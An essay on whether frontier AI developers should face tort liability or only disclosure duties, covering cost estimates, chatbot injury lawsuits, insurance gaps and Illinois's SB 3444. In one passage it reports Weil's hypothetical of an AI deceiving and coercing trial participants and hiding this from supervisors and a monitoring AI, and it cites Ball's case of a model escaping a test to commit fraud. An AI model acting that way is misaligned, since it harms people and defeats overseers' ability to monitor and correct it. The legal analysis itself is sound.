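Liability costs this company 35 times as much as disclosure. Catastrophe makes up two thirds of the expected harm to society but less than a third of the company's costs, because the company can ignore the $80 billion it could not pay. Ordinary lawsuits may therefore matter more to the company than catastrophe. At $5 million each, they cost it more once there are more than 40 a year.

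The difference affects which safety measures are worth buying for the company. Suppose a safeguard costs $150 million a year and halves the chance of catastrophe. It spares society an expected $500 million, but under strict liability it saves the company only $100 million, so the company loses money by installing it. A filter that costs the same and prevents 40 ordinary lawsuits saves the company $200 million, so the company comes out ahead.

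Under a negligence rule, a company that installed the safeguard would owe nothing for a catastrophe if courts accepted the safeguard as reasonable care. The company would save the full $200 million, so the safeguard could pay for itself. Anthropic's 2024 proposal for SB 1047 relied on a similar incentive. But the incentive works only if courts can tell which safeguards are reasonable, and victims would bear the whole loss if a catastrophe happened despite the safeguard.

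### The same sum for a company of Anthropic's size

A leading developer is now worth far more than $20 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*, reported that Anthropic planned to sell its first public shares at $70 to $78 each. The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) valued the company at no more than $1.02 trillion in the same offering. Parekh notes that the $1.4 trillion figure is fully diluted, so it includes shares the company may have to issue later, such as those for employees with stock options. The lower figure presumably leaves these out. Both figures depend on a price range Anthropic set before trading began, so neither is a market valuation.

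At either valuation, Anthropic's shareholders could lose the full $100 billion. The expected cost of the catastrophe rises to $1 billion a year and total liability to $1.5 billion, or 75 times the cost of disclosure. The expected cost of catastrophe is now twice that of ordinary lawsuits, which were the larger cost for the smaller company.

A company's valuation is not cash it can use to pay damages, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from Anthropic's public-offering documents that the company had about $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. The cash would cover $100 billion of damages, but in a bankruptcy, suppliers might compete with the victims for it. A catastrophe would also drive away customers and lower the share price long before a court ruled. Shareholders would suffer that loss with or without liability,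 so liability could cost them only the value that remained.

A large enough catastrophe would bring back the judgment-proof problem. The table compares the original $100 billion of harm with $5 trillion, the harm a pandemic started with an AI model's help might cause.

| What the company could lose | Yearly cost of a 1% chance of $100 billion in harm | Yearly cost of a 1% chance of $5 trillion in harm |
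|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (the example) | $200 million | $200 million |
| $131 billion (Anthropic's cash) | $1 billion | $1.31 billion |
| $1.02 trillion (lower valuation) | $1 billion | $10.2 billion |
| $1.4 trillion (higher valuation) | $1 billion | $14 billion |
| No limit (society's loss) | $1 billion | $50 billion |

Even at the higher valuation, the company would bear little more than a quarter of the expected loss from the larger catastrophe. But that share, $14 billion a year, is still 700 times the assumed cost of disclosure. A developer therefore has more reason to fear liability for catastrophes as it becomes more valuable. Google, Meta and Microsoft also have more to lose because of their large businesses outside AI, unless a court limits a claim to a subsidiary with few assets.

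### The lawsuits so far

The best-known American injury cases concern conversations with chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury decided whether the companies were liable.

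Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege negligence and product defects, and say that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that Adam broke its terms of use by getting around its safety measures. The case has no known verdict, and in a paper that discusses events of June 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, still counted it among the lawsuits OpenAI was facing.

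Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints on October 13 and 14, 2026. The attorneys general of eight states filed one each. Four of the others came from Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI with other lawyers. A California court is handling many of those earlier cases together. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states may consider similar claims, and each could rule differently.

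In one of the new cases, Tech Justice Law (2026) accuses OpenAI of negligence that led to the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. His father lives in Lebanon, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, so use of a company's product abroad can add to its liability risk in California's courts. KQED reported on December 1 that the families were still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible.

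Some lawsuits concern harms other than suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly made a plan for her to reduce her anti-seizure medicine. The attorneys general cite violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice.

The worked example assumes $500 million a year in payments, or 100 payments of $5 million each, which is probably too many for now. Tech Justice Law's 16 cases would cost $80 million at that rate, though other lawyers have filed cases too. With 16 lawsuits in the example, catastrophe would remain the larger cost even for the $20 billion company. The state cases could change the total again, because consumer protection laws often set a penalty for each violation and a court may count a great many violations.

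The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the attorneys general also use OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to argue that the company's agents may commit computer crimes. A law that compels such admissions could therefore give claimants evidence and increase a company's liability. The example's $20 million figure for disclosure leaves out this indirect cost.

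Claims unrelated to injury can be larger still. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025) reported that Anthropic would pay authors at least $1.5 billion, plus interest, for downloading millions of pirated books. That is 75 times the example's yearly disclosure budget. The settlement shows that a developer can owe more than a billion dollars without any catastrophe, but it is little help in estimating the cost of injury claims, because the case concerned how Anthropic obtained its data and not anything its model did to a user.

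### What insurers cover and exclude

Companies normally use insurance to turn an uncertain loss into a predictable premium, but frontier developers can do this only in part. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says OpenAI reportedly has no more than about $300 million of cover. That would pay for 60 of the ordinary lawsuits in the example, but only 0.3% of a $100 billion catastrophe.

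More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed in 2026 for the option to exclude AI-related damage from standard business policies, including product liability, professional liability and cyber insurance, according to CSIS. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests. Most existing policies date from before the spread of generative AI, and CSIS says they are generally thought to cover it. The exclusions may begin to matter when companies renew those policies.

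An insurer permitted to exclude AI may still cover it. AIG, one of the insurers that asked for permission, said it had no plans yet to use the exclusions, according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*. Some specialist insurers have begun to offer explicit AI cover, but CSIS puts their highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Insurers have trouble pricing AI liability because they have few past losses to study and cannot easily see how a customer uses or controls its models. An executive at the insurer Mosaic called AI "too much of a black box". If thousands of businesses rely on the same model, one fault could also harm them all at once, and an insurer could not use unaffected customers' premiums to pay the claims. In cyber insurance, which has similar problems, Schwarcz and Wolff found that insurers mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry. If AI insurers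 did the same, a careful developer might pay as much as a careless one.

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the document a company must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole insurance industry (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It also told them that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It listed liability among the likely results of a severe incident, along with regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

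These warnings are good evidence that Anthropic sees a gap in its insurance cover, but weak evidence of how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Shareholders may sue a company that omits a serious risk from its filing, so its lawyers have reason to list even remote dangers.

The filing also covers more ordinary liabilities. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has given indemnities with no upper limit. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, such as a customer's costs if a third party sues. CSIS describes AI companies using contracts to cap what they owe to business customers. These reports are compatible because a contract may cap most claims but leave a few unlimited. Neither kind of clause binds someone outside the contract whom the model harms. Sellers also reports that insurance did not fully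 pay for the copyright settlement, which suggests it paid part.

Even if insurers offered enough cover for catastrophes, a company with limited assets might not buy it. In Shavell's example, the person with $30,000 who insures against $100,000 of liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Similarly, the $20 billion company would pay a fair premium of $1 billion a year for $100 billion of cover, five times its own expected loss without insurance. A smaller policy would be no better, because the first $80 billion of any payout would compensate victims for losses the company could not have paid, and shareholders would still lose everything unless the policy paid more than that.

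A legislature could require developers to buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such rules can improve companies' decisions about risk, but may also keep out companies with few assets even when their activities would be worthwhile. Requiring insurance for the full $100 billion would raise the example company's catastrophe cost from $200 million to $1 billion.

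### Why a company might want protection only from catastrophes

In this example, protection from catastrophe claims would save the $20 billion company an average of $200 million a year, while protection from ordinary lawsuits would save it $500 million. The company may still prefer protection from catastrophe claims, because it can budget for 100 settlements a year, but one catastrophe would bankrupt it. A 1% yearly chance of that adds up to almost 10% over a decade. Investors who own shares in many companies may accept that risk, but founders and employees often have most of their wealth in one company.

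Liability risk also makes it more expensive to raise money. Lenders lose money if a judgment bankrupts the company, so they may charge higher interest. On $100 billion of debt, an extra tenth of a percentage point would cost $100 million a year. A very large claim could also deter new investors for years while the case was in court, even if the company eventually won. This matters to developers that have promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing.

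The limits of insurance widen the gap in cost between liability and a disclosure duty. A developer can buy some cover for ordinary claims, but not enough for a catastrophe. A legal shield would protect it much as insurance does, but without a premium, and victims would bear the losses.

Protection from catastrophe claims is also easier to ask for, because nobody can yet name the victims of a future catastrophe. The families suing OpenAI can already describe their children to legislators and reporters, and attorneys general are taking up similar complaints. OpenAI backed limited protection from catastrophe claims in Illinois's SB 3444. The financial reasons apply most strongly to companies that depend on outside money. Google, Meta and Microsoft can fund more of their AI spending from their other businesses, though those businesses also give claimants more to collect.

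### How far problems of proof reduce the cost

The worked example assumed that every claim succeeds, but problems of proof like those in the hospital example will defeat many claims. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates such problems from the judgment-proof problem. A company may escape paying because nobody can hold it responsible, or because it has too little money. If q is the chance that a claim succeeds, the company's expected cost falls to q × p × min(L, W).

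Difficulties of proof can make liability much less expensive than companies fear, but it can still cost more than disclosure. If one claim in five succeeded, the $20 billion company's liability would fall from $700 million to $140 million a year, which is still seven times the cost of disclosure. Liability payments would equal that cost only if about one claim in 35 succeeded, and the company would also have to pay its lawyers. If each of the 100 ordinary lawsuits cost $1 million to defend, a company that won them all would still spend $100 million.

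How often claimants can prove their case will depend on the type of harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, expected that it would generally be possible to trace AI harms to particular systems and hold the companies behind them responsible. Schwarcz and Wolff's example of malware written with AI is a strong exception, because the victim sees only the attack. Families who sue over a chatbot often have records of the conversations. Habib's father, for example, told KQED that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions.

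A record of the conversation shows what the model wrote, but the family must still prove that the model's words contributed to the death. The company can point to an earlier illness, other influences or the user's efforts to get around its safeguards, as OpenAI does in the Raines' case. A very large catastrophe would probably lead to a government investigation that could identify the model, but the company could still dispute whether the model caused the harm.

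The Garcia settlement fits the view that companies will pay to avoid a trial even when the law is unsettled. The companies in that case may also have wanted to end the publicity or avoid discovery. Because the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they paid a large sum because they expected to lose or a small one because the family's claim was hard to prove.

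## Are there public-interest reasons to prefer disclosure to liability?

A frontier developer that opposes liability may simply think liability is bad policy. Some legal scholars doubt that lawsuits would make AI safer, while others would put liability at the centre of AI law. If a company's position follows from a good public-interest argument, self-interest is not needed to explain it.

### Shavell's four factors

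The standard economic comparison comes from Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which a law journal published in 1984. It weighs making people pay for harm against setting safety rules in advance, and the choice depends on four things:

- whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk;
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do;
- whether anyone would sue it;
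- what each system costs to run.

Liability has the advantage when the company knows more about the risks than the regulator does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. Safety rules look better when the company could not pay damages or would probably escape a lawsuit, because the threat of damages is then weaker. Liability is usually cheaper to run, because courts act only after harm, while a regulator has to supervise every company.

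According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers have more and earlier information about their models than officials do, and some of their know-how would be hard to pass on even if the law made them share it. But a well-informed company can still misjudge the risks. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds overconfidence common in young industries with many venture-backed startups. A founder who is sure a model is safe will not spend much to avoid being sued over it. Governments also know more than developers about some dangers, such as secret weapons programmes.

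A developer worth a trillion dollars can pay for any ordinary injury, but not for a pandemic. Shavell's reasoning therefore favours liability for ordinary injuries and safety rules for the largest catastrophes. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter in a National Academy of Engineering volume, agrees that regulation works better when companies are too poor to pay, but suggests that lawsuits may be a cheaper way to control very unlikely events. An AI catastrophe could be both unaffordable and very unlikely, in which case these two considerations conflict. Still, a 1% yearly chance of $5 trillion in harm has an expected cost to society of $50 billion a year, far more than an agency would cost.

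The chance of a lawsuit varies with the harm. A family may have a transcript of the chatbot's conversations, but a hospital may never learn that a model helped its attacker. For some harms, nobody could sue successfully. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model's weights, Chinese developers learn from them, and OpenAI feels pressure to rush out a system that hurts someone. Meta would have contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold it liable.

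Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) cites estimates that only about half the money awarded in American injury litigation reaches victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. The federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries delivers about 85% to victims. A disclosure law costs little to run but doesn't compensate victims at all.

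Shavell thought liability suited ordinary accidents and regulation suited serious hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI creates risks of both kinds. His companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concluded that neither tool is necessarily better and that society generally gains from using both.

A hypothetical example with two developers shows why. Each could buy either or both of two precautions, which prevent different harms.

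| | Basic precaution | Larger safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost to each company | $5 million | $30 million |
| Harm prevented at company A | $12 million | $200 million |
| Harm prevented at company B | $12 million | $10 million |

Both companies should buy the basic precaution, but only A should buy the larger safeguard. Suppose one claim in four succeeds. Liability then leads A to buy the larger safeguard, which saves it $50 million in expected damages. Neither company buys the basic precaution, which would save each only $3 million. A regulator who cannot tell A from B does best by requiring both measures from both companies, though this wastes $20 million at B. After costs, society gains $170 million from liability alone, $164 million from regulation alone, and $184 million if the regulator requires only the basic precaution and leaves the rest to liability.

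In this comparison, regulation means a binding safety requirement. California's SB 53 is looser, because it leaves most of a safety framework's content to the developer. A law that only made A and B publish their plans would not force either to buy a precaution. Shavell's case for regulation is therefore a poor argument for replacing liability with disclosure. Disclosure could still help indirectly. If published information raised the share of successful claims from a quarter to a half, the basic precaution would save each company $6 million in damages, and both would buy it without a safety rule.

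### Why liability might not make AI safer

Schwarcz and Wolff expect greater liability to give insurers a larger role in AI safety, but they doubt that insurers would perform it well, because of their record in cyber insurance. American companies long had to report breaches of personal data but could keep most other attacks secret, so insurers had little data to learn from. Attackers also kept changing their methods. Insurers failed to foresee a surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

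Insurers mostly checked a customer's defences with long questionnaires that missed technical detail, because closer inspection might have driven the customer to a competitor. They also didn't always learn which defences had failed, because lawyers sometimes kept that information out of the record.

Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers would likewise ask for symbolic safeguards that reduce a company's legal exposure without making its models safer. They think California was wise to start with reporting. They argue that if the government had required reports of cyberattacks twenty years ago, everyone would know far more about which defences work.

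Schwarcz and Wolff's argument applies better to ordinary businesses that use AI than to the companies that develop it. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance, so it would have to pay most of a very large judgment, and its engineers can assess its safeguards better than an insurer could. Schwarcz and Wolff also accept that liability is useful for some AI risks and that regulators would face many of the same difficulties. Their argument is about prevention, and even if liability prevented nothing, it could still determine whether the developer or the victim bears the loss.

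Trout has more faith in insurers, provided that legislators intervene. He would require developers to insure against catastrophes rather than routine claims, preferably through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement by using an insurer it alone owned. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

Ball objects to liability for customers' misuse of AI. He compares AI with electricity and the telephone network, whose providers American law largely protects from claims over what customers do with the service. The victim of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, but a power company may have to pay for a fire started by its badly maintained lines. Ball would similarly hold a developer liable if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding strangers, but would let the developer earn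 protection from claims over a customer's use of the model for fraud.

Ball gives two main reasons. Negligence depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable, and a company that sells general intelligence could foresee almost anything people do. Claimants also tend to pursue the richest defendant rather than the one most at fault. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built with models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus and harmed someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue, even if its share of the blame were small.

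Ball's comparison with electricity is weakest where a developer runs the model on its own servers. A power company cannot tell whether a customer is using its electricity for fraud, but the developer can read requests, refuse them and close accounts. Ball includes monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards a developer should provide. His comparison fits better when anyone can download the weights, because the developer then cannot monitor how people use them. He argues that negligence would in practice become strict liability for such models, since a claimant could always say that a closed model would have been safer. But the developer chooses whether to publish the weights, and a court could ask whether that choice was reasonable.

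Ball's reasoning gives some public-interest support to Google and Meta, which have objected to being held responsible for other people's uses of their models. But it does not support protecting developers from liability in return for publishing documents. Under his plan, a developer would get protection if a private body licensed by the government certified that it met technical safety standards and audited it every year. The developer would lose that protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

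### Damages for near misses

Weil thinks liability can deter even a catastrophe too large for a developer to pay for, if courts make the developer pay before the catastrophe happens. When a model causes modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster, Weil would let the victims collect punitive damages that account for the disaster that could have happened.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors and a second AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing $100,000 of harm to each, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in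 punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

The $2 billion award is the right deterrent only if a dangerous system is certain to cause a smaller accident first. If c is the chance of catastrophe, H its cost and w the chance of a near miss that leads to a successful claim, the award should be c × H ÷ w. When w is one in ten, the award rises to $20 billion, which would take everything from a company with $20 billion in assets, and the judgment-proof problem would return. Weil accepts that his scheme fails if such near misses are unlikely, or if the measures that prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones.

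Punitive damages also face legal obstacles. American courts normally require malice or recklessness before they award them, and claimants could seldom prove either in an AI case. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would satisfy the Constitution, and the punitive damages in Weil's example are 200 times the ordinary damages. Weil replies that some precedents allow high multiples and that state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but they could not override a constitutional limit.

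Liability would require a jury to estimate the chance of a disaster that never occurred. Weil replies that a regulator must make the same estimate, at least implicitly, to decide how strict a rule should be, and must make it before any system has failed. A jury would have evidence from the failure itself.

Weil wants strict liability. Under negligence, a company has to take only well-established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable models safe. A company that must pay for harm even if it took those precautions has a reason to look for new ones. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) adds that legislators could require insurance and send part of any punitive damages to a fund for AI safety. He has since kept the main elements of this proposal, and Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk in which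 he would propose strict liability, punitive damages and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

Weil does not think liability is enough. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he points out that rivals can copy a discovery in safety research, so the company that paid for it receives only part of the benefit and will do too little research. He suggests prizes and public subsidies. Strong liability might also push developers to countries with weaker rules, and it would do little to constrain officials if a government took over the leading companies.

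### Disclosure as a help to liability

Many of these scholars want disclosure whatever they think of lawsuits. Weil and Arnold, writing for themselves and not for the Institute for Law & AI, argued in 2025 that disclosure makes liability work better. It gives claimants evidence, and it shows developers and business customers the risk, which helps them agree in advance on who will pay if something goes wrong. Weil and Arnold think the case for liability is strongest when a model harms someone who never used it, because a bystander has no contract with the developer and cannot negotiate such an agreement.

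Weil and Arnold compare AI with climate change. The dangers of burning fossil fuels have been public for decades, but information alone did not make companies pay for the damage. Weil and Arnold see liability as the nearest thing AI has to a carbon tax. They accept that a company may use its compliance with good practices as evidence of reasonable care. But they say that a safe harbor in return for light measures such as disclosure would be historically unusual and would leave developers with little reason to do anything the law did not list.

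Schwarcz and Wolff disagree with them about how much liability can achieve, but both pairs want companies to produce more information. None of the four treats disclosure as a reason to remove existing liability. A company can therefore cite either pair to support disclosure laws, but not to support replacing liability for catastrophes with disclosure.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026, *Harvard Journal on Legislation*) nearly reverses the preference attributed to the industry. Dickinson would leave new technologies mostly to the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case, and he distrusts statutes written for one technology. His examples include early elevator laws. New York required seats for women who operated elevators and barred them from working before 7 a.m., while Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Meanwhile,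 courts had managed with the ordinary duty of reasonable care.

Dickinson cites regulatory capture as one reason for restraint. A technology statute concentrates its benefits on a few companies and spreads small losses across everyone else, so the companies lobby harder and help write the rules meant to limit them. This is a reason to be equally wary of a disclosure law that developers helped draft and a statute that shields them from lawsuits. Judges are harder to lobby, though well-funded defendants can settle the cases most likely to set precedents against them.

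Dickinson applies existing law to AI without much difficulty when a chatbot defames someone, because defamation depends on fault and publication and does not require a human author. He finds it harder when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and nobody can identify the design error. Ball sees more danger in leaving such questions to the courts. He argues that one bad ruling could set back American AI by months during a race with China. Both distrust a central regulator, which leads Dickinson to prefer lawsuits and Ball to prefer limits on them.

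### Does uncertainty justify less liability?

Anthropic said it sought disclosure first because the risks were not yet clear enough for precise rules. This is a good argument against a detailed list of compulsory tests, but a much weaker one against liability, which needs no such list. Weil and Arnold consider uncertainty one of the best reasons to use liability, because companies can choose their own precautions and people do not have to agree about a risk beforehand.

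In 2024, Anthropic proposed that SB 1047 rely more on liability than on enforcement before harm occurs. The proposal was consistent with this reasoning, but it also suited the company's interest.

Uncertainty can justify some caution about liability. A company that cannot predict what a court will call reasonable may take excessive precautions or withhold a useful product. Jurors who know that an accident happened may also overestimate how easy it was to foresee. But legislators could respond by defining reasonable care more clearly, or by letting a company cite a good safety protocol in its defence, as Anthropic proposed. They would not need to remove liability for catastrophes, where the uncertainty and the potential harm to victims are greatest.

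The other companies mostly relied on different arguments. OpenAI preferred federal law to SB 1047, but that is an argument about which government should make the rules, not a reason to limit liability under federal law. Meta objected that developers could not control how other people used their models. This objection is relevant to liability, most directly for models that anyone can download, which Meta had built its strategy around.

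### Telling belief from interest

When a company's view matches its interest, outsiders learn little about why it holds the view. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be principled, meaning that it follows its principles even when they cost it money, or purely self-interested. A principled company might support a disclosure law 80% of the time and a self-interested one 90% of the time. If the company supports the law, the chance that it is principled is 47%, close to the original 50%. If it instead accepts a rule that would cost it a lot of money, which a principled company might do 40% of the time and a self-interested one 5%, the chance rises to 89%. These percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would show the same contrast, because both kinds of company have reason to support a law that costs them little.

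The fact that a belief matches a company's interests doesn't prove that it is false or insincere. People who think AI can be built safely are more likely to found AI companies, and those who run them hear more about the cost of lawsuits than a victim's family does. They may sincerely come to believe what suits them. Trout's argument could also be right even though his employer would gain if legislators required AI insurance.

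A company's support for a costly rule is better evidence of sincerity when the text is specific, the bill might pass and the rule would not hurt rivals even more. SB 1047 came closest to meeting these conditions. Musk endorsed it although it would have covered xAI. Anthropic cautiously supported it when the company could have stayed silent, but only after legislators had removed much of what it disliked. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to the bill, as they would have done whether they were protecting their interests or sincerely thought it harmful. None of the companies is known to have asked for strict liability or compulsory insurance, which could cost them far more than any disclosure law they have supported.

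Another way to test a company's reasons is to see whether it follows them when they support a law it dislikes. If it opposes detailed rules because the risks are uncertain, it should be more willing to accept liability. Opposing liability because juries are unpredictable should likewise make it more willing to accept clear safety rules. A company that used each argument in turn and accepted neither kind of law would look self-interested. Anthropic did better on this test in 2024 than in 2026, when its draft federal bill narrowed a power to block models that the company had publicly proposed. OpenAI argued in 2024 for federal rules in place of California's. Altman later told the Senate that requiring federal approval before release would be disastrous, but OpenAI's 2026 plan included compulsory federal evaluations.

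A company can also keep a position after its incentives change. OpenAI and Microsoft called for licensing in 2023, when no licensing bill was close to passing, but by 2025 their leaders wanted minimal regulation. They may have changed their minds honestly, but Altman could have given his reason, American leadership in AI, in 2023 too. Amodei's explanation for moving beyond disclosure is also incomplete, because he had already asked for mandatory tests in 2023. Google and Meta have more consistently opposed liability for other people's uses of their AI, but their interests have also stayed the same.

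The companies' incentives are changing again. Liability for catastrophes becomes more expensive for Anthropic as its value grows, and selling shares will bring in investors who may want protection from that liability. OpenAI faces a growing number of injury lawsuits, which makes a safe harbor more attractive to it. Both companies rejected blanket protection in their June 2026 plans. If Congress proposes a bill that generously protects them and they ask for that protection to be removed, self-interest will be a much less convincing explanation for their position.

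## Can a disclosure law protect a company from lawsuits and stricter laws?

A disclosure law can save a company more than it costs to comply with. If the law includes a safe harbor, it protects companies that publish the required documents from some lawsuits. If a federal disclosure law preempts state law, companies avoid stricter state rules. Even a law with neither clause may convince legislators and voters that the problem has been dealt with, so that they stop asking for anything stricter.

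### The liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, offered developers protection from lawsuits over "critical harms" in return for publishing safety documents. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2026.

A critical harm occurs when a frontier model causes or materially enables the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also happen because someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

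Smaller harms would have stayed under ordinary law. In the hospital example, the family and the hospital group could still have sued the developer, because one death and $80 million in losses are far below the thresholds. Even a $5 billion cyberattack would have fallen outside the shield if people had directed it throughout. But if terrorists had released a virus that a model helped them make, the developer could have claimed protection, even though people planned and carried out the attack.

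The threshold could also have made a larger disaster cheaper for the developer than a smaller one. Suppose a careless developer's model, acting autonomously, seriously injures 99 people, and the developer owes each of them $5 million, or $495 million in total. If the model seriously injures a 100th person, the developer may owe nothing. California's definition of catastrophic risk counts only harm from a single incident, but SB 3444 had no such limit. A developer might therefore have argued that many separate injuries added up to one critical harm, though a court could well have rejected that reading.

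The shield in SB 3444 covered any model that was trained with more than 10^26 operations or whose computing cost more than $100 million, whereas California's SB 1047 had required both. Such thresholds normally decide which companies have to follow a rule, but in SB 3444 they decided which companies could get protection. The developer of a model below both thresholds would have remained fully liable for the same disaster.

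To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety and security protocol and, when it released the model, a transparency report. The protocol had to summarise seven topics, including how the developer tests for critical harms, protects unreleased weights and monitors models in use. The report had to summarise the test results. The developer could redact both documents to protect trade secrets. It needed neither document if it did not expect the model to differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. The bill set no minimum level of safety for the protocol and did not require an outside audit.

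The protection also required the developer to have followed its protocol before releasing the model. Read literally, this condition did not cover conduct after the release, so a company might have kept its protection even if it then stopped monitoring the model.

A developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would have had no protection. Recklessness generally means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. If engineers forgot to turn on a filter that blocks questions about viruses, the developer would probably have been negligent but not reckless, and victims could not have collected from it. If executives knew that the filter did not work and released the model regardless, victims might have won, but they would have needed internal records to prove what the executives knew.

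Most large developers could have met the conditions with little extra work. Under one clause, a developer could qualify by complying with another state's substantially similar safety framework. Large developers already had to comply with California's SB 53, so a court might have found that they qualified without doing anything new. A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. In 2025, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to accept much the same two substitutes for California's rules. These would have spared a company duplicate paperwork in California, and in Illinois they would also have protected it from lawsuits. The resemblance does not show that OpenAI wrote the Illinois bill.

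The shield alone would have saved companies little, because Illinois cannot decide what victims may claim under other states' laws. Illinois has about 4% of the American population. If it also had 4% of the victims, a trillion-dollar company that expected to lose $1 billion a year to catastrophe claims would have saved at most about $40 million a year. The shield would have been worth far more if other states or Congress had copied it.

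### OpenAI's reasons and Anthropic's objection

OpenAI said it supported approaches like SB 3444 because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for the bill and warned against a patchwork of state requirements that could "create friction without meaningfully improving safety", according to PPC Land (2026).

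These reasons support uniform disclosure rules, but they do not explain why the victims of a negligent developer should lose their claims. A defender of the bill could answer that the shield gave companies a reason to publish and follow a protocol, since the bill set no penalty for failing to do so. But legislators could have written a penalty into the bill, as California and New York had done. OpenAI told Politico that it wanted to work with Illinois on a framework with penalties similar to those in the two states. Two months later, OpenAI rejected blanket safe harbors in its federal plan.

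The bill would have removed the claims that victims of the largest disasters are most likely to be able to prove. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That is an overstatement, because developers would have remained liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct.

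Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that people harmed by highly dangerous activities do not usually have to prove intent or recklessness, and often do not have to prove fault at all. She thought it would be very hard to prove that a company had intentionally caused harm through AI. Weil, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill "pretty indefensible". He objected that it would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement. The bill's text supports his criticism, although a developer that broke its own protocol before release would have lost the protection.

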